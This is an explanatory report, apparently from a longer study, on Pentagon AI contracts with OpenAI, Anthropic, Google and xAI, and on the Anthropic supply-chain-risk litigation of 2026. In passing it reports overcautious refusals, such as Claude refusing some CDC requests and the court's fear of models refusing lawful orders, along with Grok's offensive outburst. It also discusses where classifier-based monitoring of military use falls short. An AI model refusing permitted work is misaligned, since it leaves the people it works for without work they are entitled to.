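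The public evidence does not show whether Musk had an unfair advantage. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) notes that he had spent months cutting other companies' federal contracts, but he had also fallen out publicly with President Trump in June, which makes a political favour less likely. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* lists the AIQ Phase award as the result of full and open competition, but that label does not show when xAI joined the competition or how officials compared it with its rivals.

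xAI's defenders could say that Grok's outburst had little bearing on military work. The public chatbot answers strangers on a social network and follows instructions that a government version need not share. But the episode showed how badly a model's behaviour can go wrong soon after an update that its maker has praised, and a customer that relies on the model to summarise intelligence should worry about that even if the model never says anything offensive.

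Heidy Khlaaf, who criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy change, thought the Pentagon should have insisted on outside testing. She said in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that some experimental projects may not need a risk assessment, but these awards were for "critical national security challenges". She argued that armies have always required independent checks of suppliers' claims about systems that lives depend on. Her objection applies to all four developers, and Grok is the easiest example.

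In February 2026, a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to Hegseth objected to his plan to put Grok on the Pentagon's network, citing reports that Grok had promoted Holocaust denial and generated sexual deepfakes of children. In March, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a request for a copy of the Pentagon's agreement with xAI and an explanation of its safeguards against leaks of classified data.

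### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff now access these companies' models through GenAI.mil, a website for unclassified work that Hegseth introduced to the whole workforce by email in December 2025. Google's Gemini was the only model at first, and Google Cloud (2025) announced on 9 December that Gemini would be available to 3 million civilian and military personnel. In a separate post, Google Cloud described the platform as building on the $200 million award but did not make clear whether that contract paid for it.

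The Pentagon cleared the site for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Claude had been running through Palantir since 2024 at Impact Level 6, which covers information classified up to Secret.

Grok and ChatGPT took longer to arrive on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon planned to add Grok in early 2026 and promised staff "real-time global insights" from X, according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk’s xAI To Power Military AI Platform*. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to follow in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026) in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. Both models joined on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*; Claude was not added with them. ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military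 gets its own ChatGPT today*.

Google said staff would use the site for tasks such as summarising policy handbooks and drafting emails. By June 2026, officials were boasting that they used it to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). A special task force was also helping army units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to streamline their work, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026).

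Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly. The site had almost 1.7 million users by the start of July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, more than 2 million people used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about two thirds of everyone with access, but the count includes people who asked only one question.

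Supporters of military work can cite GenAI.mil as good evidence that blanket bans were too broad. Most of its known uses are office tasks that would bother few people at any other employer, and OpenAI's rule before 2024 could have forbidden all of them. The reports give Congress some reason for concern, though about accuracy rather than violence, because it relies on them to oversee the Pentagon and a figure invented by a model could mislead it.

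Critics can point to the Pentagon's own launch announcement for the site, in which the CDAO looked forward to a force where "every warfighter wields frontier AI as a force multiplier". Office work is no easier to separate from warfare on GenAI.mil than it was under the old usage policies. An airborne division's paperwork, for example, includes plans for moving troops into battle, and some of it may be unclassified.

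### What the contracts say about limits

None of the four companies published its 2025 contract. Outsiders know about the limits mostly from the announcements, in which only two of the companies mentioned their usage policies.

| Company | Work it described | Limits it mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Improving health care for service members, handling purchasing data, cyber defence | All uses must be consistent with its usage policies |
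| Anthropic | Prototypes trained further on Pentagon data; anticipating hostile uses of AI | "Strict usage policies", without details |
| Google | Cloud computing, AI chips and agents | None |
| xAI | Custom models for national security, with classified use to follow | None |

OpenAI (2025) wrote that the project would help the Pentagon transform its "administrative operations". The Pentagon described the same contract as covering "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI meant the first pilots and the Pentagon meant everything the agreement allowed. But readers would not have learned from OpenAI's post that the contract covered warfighting.

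OpenAI's statement about its usage policies contains the clearest limit in any of the announcements. But OpenAI did not say whether the contract was tied to the June 2025 version of the policies or would follow later edits, who would decide whether the Pentagon had broken the policies, or what would happen if it had.

In its lawsuit, Anthropic later described two conditions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It is also unclear whether these were part of the July 2025 contract or of the terms under which the Pentagon already used Claude through Palantir. Google and xAI may have negotiated limits, but neither publicly indicated that it had.

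A limit in a prototype agreement may also disappear when the prototype succeeds. Of 18 weapon projects that GAO examined, ten planned to move to standard contracts for production, mainly so that officials could see more of the supplier's costs. A developer making the same move would have to renegotiate its limits with officials whom Hegseth ordered in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" clauses in AI contracts.

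## Anthropic refuses an "any lawful use" clause, 2026

Of the Pentagon's four main AI suppliers, Anthropic had published the most detailed limits on military work, but by January 2026 it had relaxed many of them for the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin later described the terms in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon used Claude through partner companies, which had accepted a looser usage policy than the public one. That policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The remaining restrictions included two that had been there throughout, bans on "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

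Both were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not monitor or control Claude on the Pentagon's networks.

### From the January order to the ultimatum

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website for its whole workforce. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

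On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, made the demand a general policy. In a section of his AI strategy memorandum headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This left Michael little room to compromise with a single supplier.

The talks became harder after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January. Axios reported in February that the military had used Claude in the operation, though the details of how it was used are not public. Michael later wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.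 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But Anthropic itself submitted press reports to the court that said it had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in capturing Maduro.

This is weak evidence that Anthropic would have interfered. Lin noted that the executive might have been asking whether Claude could do the job, whether the operation was legal, or something else. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the final break that Anthropic had no objection to it. Still, officials planning a secret raid would understandably dislike a supplier asking about it afterwards.

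On 24 February Hegseth led a Pentagon delegation that met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's contractors. He might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

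Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. But he said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" allow the two remaining uses.

President Trump responded on social media the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, including non-military work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

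Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer nevertheless ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates the order to 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's account of the appeals court's opinion dates it to 6 March.

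### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon argued that a company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Congress and the courts already limit what soldiers and spies can do. Voters can remove the president who commands them, but they cannot remove Amodei. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

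Commanders also need to know before an operation whether a tool will be available, but it is unclear what counts as "mass surveillance" or "autonomous warfare". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A ship's crew with a missile a minute away would have no time to call. Lin took the remark as an offer to allow exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Both readings can be right, because a company that offers exceptions on request still decides each request.

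Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, said companies may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the maker of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. An army that has built its planning around one model cannot easily replace it during a war.

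The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the two purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, accepting the limits would have barely affected its plans at the time, and the dispute was mainly about who would decide how Claude is used in future. But the Pentagon's intentions can change, and its own directive does not forbid autonomous weapons.

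All this gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to declare Anthropic a danger to national security. Anthropic accepted the first point, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move to another supplier. In court, the government said ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor, when other companies build its model into their products. Lin replied that existing rules on excluded companies already cover many subcontracts and that Michael had not raised this problem when he recommended the designation.

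### Anthropic's reasons for the two limits

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Language models sometimes give answers that their makers neither intended nor foresaw, and a mistake is more dangerous when no person checks it. If a model misidentifies a hospital as an ammunition depot, an analyst can look at the picture again, but an autonomous weapon would attack. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations.

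This argument is about current technology, so it should weaken as the models improve. The Pentagon can also partly judge the matter for itself, because the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it. Anthropic could have given its warning and left the decision to the Pentagon. But tests can only cover situations that the testers think of, and a developer that believes its product will kill the wrong people has an ordinary moral reason not to sell it for that purpose.

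Anthropic's main concern about surveillance was the law. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance" and that current laws did not anticipate this. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain the location records of a million people but have too few analysts to study them all, so most of those people keep some privacy in practice. Claude could go through every record and work out who visits which church, clinic or political meeting. If the law mainly restricts how the agency gets the records, this analysis may be legal, and an "any lawful use" clause would then permit it.

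The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic on this point in a brief describing how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026). Amodei also worried that Claude might be unreliable here and collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The obvious objection is that Congress should decide whether a law is out of date. Anthropic can lobby for a better law, but writing its preferred rule into a contract gets it the same result without a vote. Anthropic's best reply is that the rule applied only to Claude, and the government could buy from any of the three other developers with Pentagon contracts. That reply would be less convincing if all four had insisted on the same limits, because the industry would then have been setting surveillance policy for the whole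 military.

Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". By then it had agreed to drop nearly every other restriction for this customer, so the claim was about two bans that still allowed a great deal of military work.

### Foreigners, and targets that a person approves

The ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans. The Pentagon could have used Claude to search the messages of millions of Iranians or Germans without violating it. Anthropic had permitted foreign intelligence work in its 2024 usage exceptions and never proposed to withdraw that permission. Its argument about outdated law does not explain why the ban covered only Americans. American law protects foreigners abroad from American spying much less than it protects Americans, so by Anthropic's reasoning foreigners had a greater need for a contractual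 limit.

The ban on lethal autonomous warfare did not cover targeting in which a person makes the final decision. Claude could read the intelligence, suggest a list of buildings and rank them, as long as an officer then chose which to attack. The value of the officer's review depends on how much time they have and what else they can check. An officer who approves a hundred targets in an afternoon is probably relying mostly on the software.

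In June 2026, Amodei confirmed how narrow this limit was. In a Bloomberg interview about Claude's reported role in US targeting systems, he discussed the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that the United States had begun within about a day of its break with Anthropic. Amnesty International called it an unlawful American strike that killed 156 people, 120 of them children, and Human Rights Watch said it should be investigated as a war crime. Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude for the strike, but that this kind of use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

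These remarks do not show that Claude had any part in the strike, and Amodei did not defend the strike by explaining how Anthropic's contract terms would have applied to it. Both of his statements fit what Lin found about those terms, since Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had restricted only autonomous killing. But they show that the limit depended on whether a person made the decision, regardless of how many civilians died. If Amnesty is right that the strike was unlawful, an "any lawful use" clause would not have allowed it either. But the Pentagon's own lawyers would normally judge that before an attack.

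### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had issued two designations against Anthropic, each under a different law (Anthropic, 2026), and the company challenged both on 9 March. Congress requires challenges under the newer law to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic brought its other case before Lin in San Francisco.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
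|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage and malicious additions, but also "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Two courts had already ruled differently in the spring. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation before her. AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that the government then removed the risk labels and cleared the way for employees and contractors to keep using Claude. But on 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's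 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses. MeriTalk reported that this left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies.

### Judge Lin finds retaliation

The government's case before Lin rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic answered with evidence that it could do neither, because a deployed model doesn't change and Anthropic cannot access it. To update Claude, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests and can decline to install.

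The government did not dispute this. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael still warned of a shutdown during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future versions. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that only "trust" distinguished Anthropic from its competitors, and that the government had lost trust in the company largely because of its public statements. Michael had written that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

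On this basis Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She pointed out that the Pentagon had given the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the two bans in place. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national defence days before he called it a threat. Since then, officials had discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, including for cybersecurity. It is hard to believe that the government would discuss such work with a company it seriously suspected of sabotage.

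Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition. Section 3252 is aimed at covert attacks by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had broken its own procedures, which call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not include the discussion of less drastic measures that the law requires. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

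The finding about motive is the most disputable part of the ruling. Michael listed Anthropic's insistence on its terms as a risk before he mentioned the press, and Hegseth complained in his announcement of a "veto" as well as "sanctimonious rhetoric". The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin answered that nobody had raised a supply chain concern until the dispute became public, although the limits had existed for two years. But Hegseth's January order was also new, so the timing fits a dispute over contract terms almost as well as it fits retaliation. The contractor ban is better evidence of a wish to punish, because it went far beyond removing Claude from military systems.

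Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier. She did not order it to buy from Anthropic or to accept the company's limits.

### What it means to "manipulate" a model

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit wrote for a majority that included Judge Neomi Rao. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252 but held that the 2018 law was broader. Under that law, a supply chain risk can arise if any person might "manipulate" a product's design or operation to "deny" its function to the government.

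The majority gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, close to "control" or "adjust". Anthropic influences what Claude will do or refuse each time it trains a new version. If the model then refuses a lawful order, the military loses a function it was counting on. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes them.

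This reading also answered Anthropic's argument that it could not access a deployed model. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon will need newer versions, which Anthropic also trains. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

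The worry about refusals has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could be disastrous. But the two disputed limits were contract terms, which could not make Claude shut down. If the danger comes from how developers train their models, the Pentagon faces it with every supplier, and removing the two limits would not have eliminated it.

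Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She therefore thought the law covered deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

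She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The majority's reading seems to allow this, since every AI developer shapes its models through training. The law still requires the secretary to find a significant risk to national security, but a court that defers heavily to that finding will rarely overturn it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

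The difference between the two laws explains why the courts disagreed about whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The courts may have differed on free speech partly because Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which contained the most hostile language and did the least to protect military systems.

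The courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon should have heard Anthropic's side first. Lin ruled that it should have, since nothing was urgent enough to justify skipping that step. She cited an August decision in which the D.C. Circuit itself had required advance notice for Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the need to act quickly excused the Pentagon. It added that any error was harmless, because Anthropic had been able to respond after 19 March and Hegseth had rejected its arguments in June.

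### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive. It also complained that an American company now received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

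The court had not decided the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until the full court takes the case.

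Anthropic risked far more by refusing than the roughly $2 million the Pentagon had committed to its contract at signing. It told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and cost it at least half its business with defence contractors and other Pentagon-connected clients. Anthropic had reason to estimate high, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate, and Lin's injunction prevented much of the loss. Amodei had also known about the threat for two days when he refused. That makes the refusal better evidence of commitment than Google's departure from Project Maven, which followed a staff revolt.

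It did not secure the limits themselves. By early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System. If so, the two bans no longer restrict anything the Pentagon does.

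## OpenAI and Google accept classified work on broader terms, 2026

OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified networks on 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic for refusing an "any lawful use" clause. Google signed a similar agreement in April. Both companies had already deleted their old bans. Turner notes that Hegseth's January memorandum gave all AI contractors, including these two, 180 days (until 8 July) to accept such a clause.

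OpenAI said it had accepted the clause without giving up its limits. Altman said the Pentagon shared OpenAI's opposition to domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on "human responsibility for the use of force". The second limit could still allow fully autonomous weapons, since a commander can be responsible for a strike even if no person chose the target. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) pointed out that this limit was weaker than Anthropic's ban on such weapons and close to existing Pentagon policy.

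The next day OpenAI published some of the contract's wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The document also lists three red lines, two of which match Anthropic's.

### What the contract adds to existing law

The published contract wording begins by letting the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety protocols. The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, so that condition hardly restricts it. OpenAI's post presents the red lines as simple and absolute, but the matching clauses in the contract are narrower.

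| Red line in the post | What the contract forbids | What this adds to existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| No directing autonomous weapons | Directing them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No new ban |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules | No new ban |
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; after an amendment in March, any intentional domestic surveillance of them | A limit on using purchased data |

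The condition in the weapons clause may rarely apply, because Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not require a person to approve each strike. The contract also requires rigorous testing of autonomous systems, which the directive already requires.

Repeating a Pentagon directive in the contract still has some use, because OpenAI could then treat a breach as grounds for ending the contract. A supplier would ordinarily have no say if the Pentagon broke its own directive.

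OpenAI also said that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow them even if the government later loosened them. That protection would be valuable, especially since a presidential memorandum in June ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. But the published wording gives a date only for the directive, in the sentence about testing. The ban on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, which the Pentagon could argue means whatever policy is in force. OpenAI may have a stronger clause that it has not published.

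Anthropic had rejected terms with a similar weakness. A person familiar with its negotiations told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had offered to include some of the company's language on surveillance and autonomy. Anthropic thought the offer did too little to stop the Pentagon from setting the limits aside when it saw fit.

The February wording on surveillance mostly listed laws that the Pentagon had to obey anyway, including the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. It banned only "unconstrained" monitoring, and almost any official programme has some constraints. It also allowed domestic law enforcement within the limits of the law, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the army's role in policing.

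This left a large gap. Legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) say agencies may lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers and analyse it with AI. In practice, that can amount to mass surveillance. Amodei had given the same reason for refusing an "any lawful use" clause.

After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on an amendment, which the company published on 2 March. It forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of US persons or nationals and expressly covers the purchase and use of commercial data. This is the clearest case in the published text of a limit that goes beyond existing law. The two sides had not formally signed the amendment when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) appeared on 3 March.

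The amendment covers only surveillance that is intentional. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that this word was "the get out of jail free card". For example, analysts could feed a model the phone records of everyone who has called a foreign suspect, including thousands of Americans, and say that they were studying the suspect and had picked up the Americans by accident. The amendment also does not protect foreigners abroad.

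OpenAI said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the models without a new agreement. This promise does not appear in the published contract wording. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the army, told The Intercept that he did not believe it was in the contract, because the promise would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but OpenAI could answer him by publishing the clause.

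### What OpenAI can see on a classified network

OpenAI argued that its technical safeguards made its red lines easier to enforce than Anthropic's. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep "full discretion" over its safety systems, and have staff with security clearances work alongside the Pentagon. OpenAI said this would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines. It wrote that other developers had weakened their models' safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies.

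Cloud-only hosting keeps the models in data centres and off "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI reasoned that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but one with a working link could receive its target from a data centre. Bloomberg noted that cloud networks can run automated decision-making systems, although they are easier to cut off if something goes wrong. OpenAI may also have given up little by keeping its models off drones. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's large language models are too big and slow to run on one.

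A model can be part of a weapon system without choosing targets. OpenAI joined a team in the Pentagon's $100 million drone swarm contest, and its models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions. The company said this work complied with its usage policy.

OpenAI's safety systems include classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers into categories such as "harmless" and "possible surveillance". A classifier could probably flag a request to profile everyone who attended a protest in Ohio. It would be less reliable with a list of numbered phones and locations, because the list may not show whose phones they are or how the analyst got the data. The weapons rules depend on how officers review suggested targets, but a classifier cannot detect whether an officer will study a list for an hour or approve it in ten seconds, because the review happens outside the model.

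Cleared staff can find out some of these things by asking, but OpenAI's engineers are there partly to help the customer use the product. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages the outlet obtained through a lawsuit, including OpenAI's contract amendment of 27 February. The amendment allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. An engineer who saw a breach there could report it to cleared colleagues, but could not lawfully tell the public classified details.

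The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The heading supports OpenAI's claim that it negotiated some form of oversight, but outsiders cannot tell how strong that oversight is. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but by September the government had not yet released those two companies' contracts for classified work.

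The same papers show that in 2025 all four developers had agreed to receive briefings on military missions, advise the Pentagon on AI strategy and refine their models for areas including intelligence analysis and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told The Intercept that this cast some doubt on the companies' supposed limits. The phrase "autonomous systems" is weak evidence of work on weapons, though, because it can also refer to unarmed vehicles such as supply trucks.

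According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a disputed document describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February suggested that OpenAI had accepted the terms. A government lawyer confirmed that the disputed document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI said it was an early draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. The Pentagon said no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

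The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such models, but poor evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply them. Heidy Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean a model that does not refuse to work with classified papers, as Anthropic had promised with Claude Gov. The February amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text.

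### The principles of July 2026

In July OpenAI published its own broader limits on national security and police work. The principles in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) apply to all the company's work in these areas, including the existing Pentagon agreement. OpenAI had consulted staff and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process.

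Under the principles, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, or high-stakes decisions and the use of force "without appropriate human judgment". It also will not help anyone commit war crimes or evade legal limits and oversight. These promises restrict only OpenAI. As far as is publicly known, the Pentagon's contract still allows all lawful purposes, so OpenAI would have to enforce any stricter principle through its filters or by withdrawing from the contract.

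The surveillance principle protects more people than the contract. It covers everyone within a government's jurisdiction, so a foreign student in Texas has the same protection as a citizen. It also rules out both punishing people for exercising their rights and using AI to infer sensitive traits, such as religion, in order to disadvantage them. But, much like the February contract, it forbids only "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and analysis, so government officials still decide what to authorize.

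OpenAI says appropriate human judgment over the use of force requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions under which a system operates, including the type of target, how long the system may run, the area it may cover and any other constraints. Such judgment, the company says, "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action".

Suppose a commander sends out a drone programmed to attack any tank within a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours. The drone finds a tank and destroys it without further human approval. The commander set the target type, the area and the time limit, so this could satisfy OpenAI's definition. Yet the drone is an autonomous weapon, because it selected the target itself.

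This is hard to reconcile with the red line OpenAI had announced in February, "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The company says its earlier restrictions are consistent with the principles. That can be true if the red line remains a stricter rule for the Pentagon contract. But if OpenAI now interprets the red line in light of the principles, it forbids only autonomous weapons that operate without enough human planning, which is close to Directive 3000.09.

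In its principles, OpenAI warns that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to check its work, a problem that the published contract wording does not address. OpenAI requires judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", but it did not set a minimum time for review. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation has asked Congress for a "five-second rule" to stop operators from rubber-stamping a machine's choices, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Five seconds is not long to decide whether a building is a barracks or a school, but an outsider could at least check whether a weapon's design allowed for it.

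The principles do not categorically exclude targeting or offensive operations, but systems that automate large parts of targeting get "heightened scrutiny". The January 2024 policy probably forbade ranking targets for an attack, whereas OpenAI could now approve it.

OpenAI argues that offence and defence are hard to separate because the same operation can be either, depending on its purpose and context. That is right, and the Anduril project had already shown how broadly a defensive purpose can be interpreted. The argument is also more candid than OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 contract, which described mostly office work and cyber defence. But the difficulty of separating offence from defence does not show that OpenAI should support both. It could have kept its models out of targeting altogether, which is an easier limit to recognize.

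OpenAI expects its decisions on particular projects to build up a body of "case law" that will clarify the principles. It promised to share these precedents only "with the company", so outsiders will know that it scrutinizes targeting projects but not which ones it has approved. Courts, by contrast, publish their rulings, so anyone can see how a rule has developed and argue that a judge has departed from it.

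In August, OpenAI promised public bodies responsible for overseeing the military $5 million over the next year in training, technical support and credits for its products (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). It also plans to test tools that let authorized reviewers examine what officials asked an AI system, what it answered and how the answers affected a decision. The findings would belong to the reviewers and stay within government.

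Such records would help an inspector far more than a published principle. But $5 million is a small sum to share among the oversight bodies of several democracies, and part of it is credit to spend with OpenAI. Reviewers might rely on OpenAI's models to check the government's use of those same models, though OpenAI said it would make the tools work with other developers' systems where feasible.

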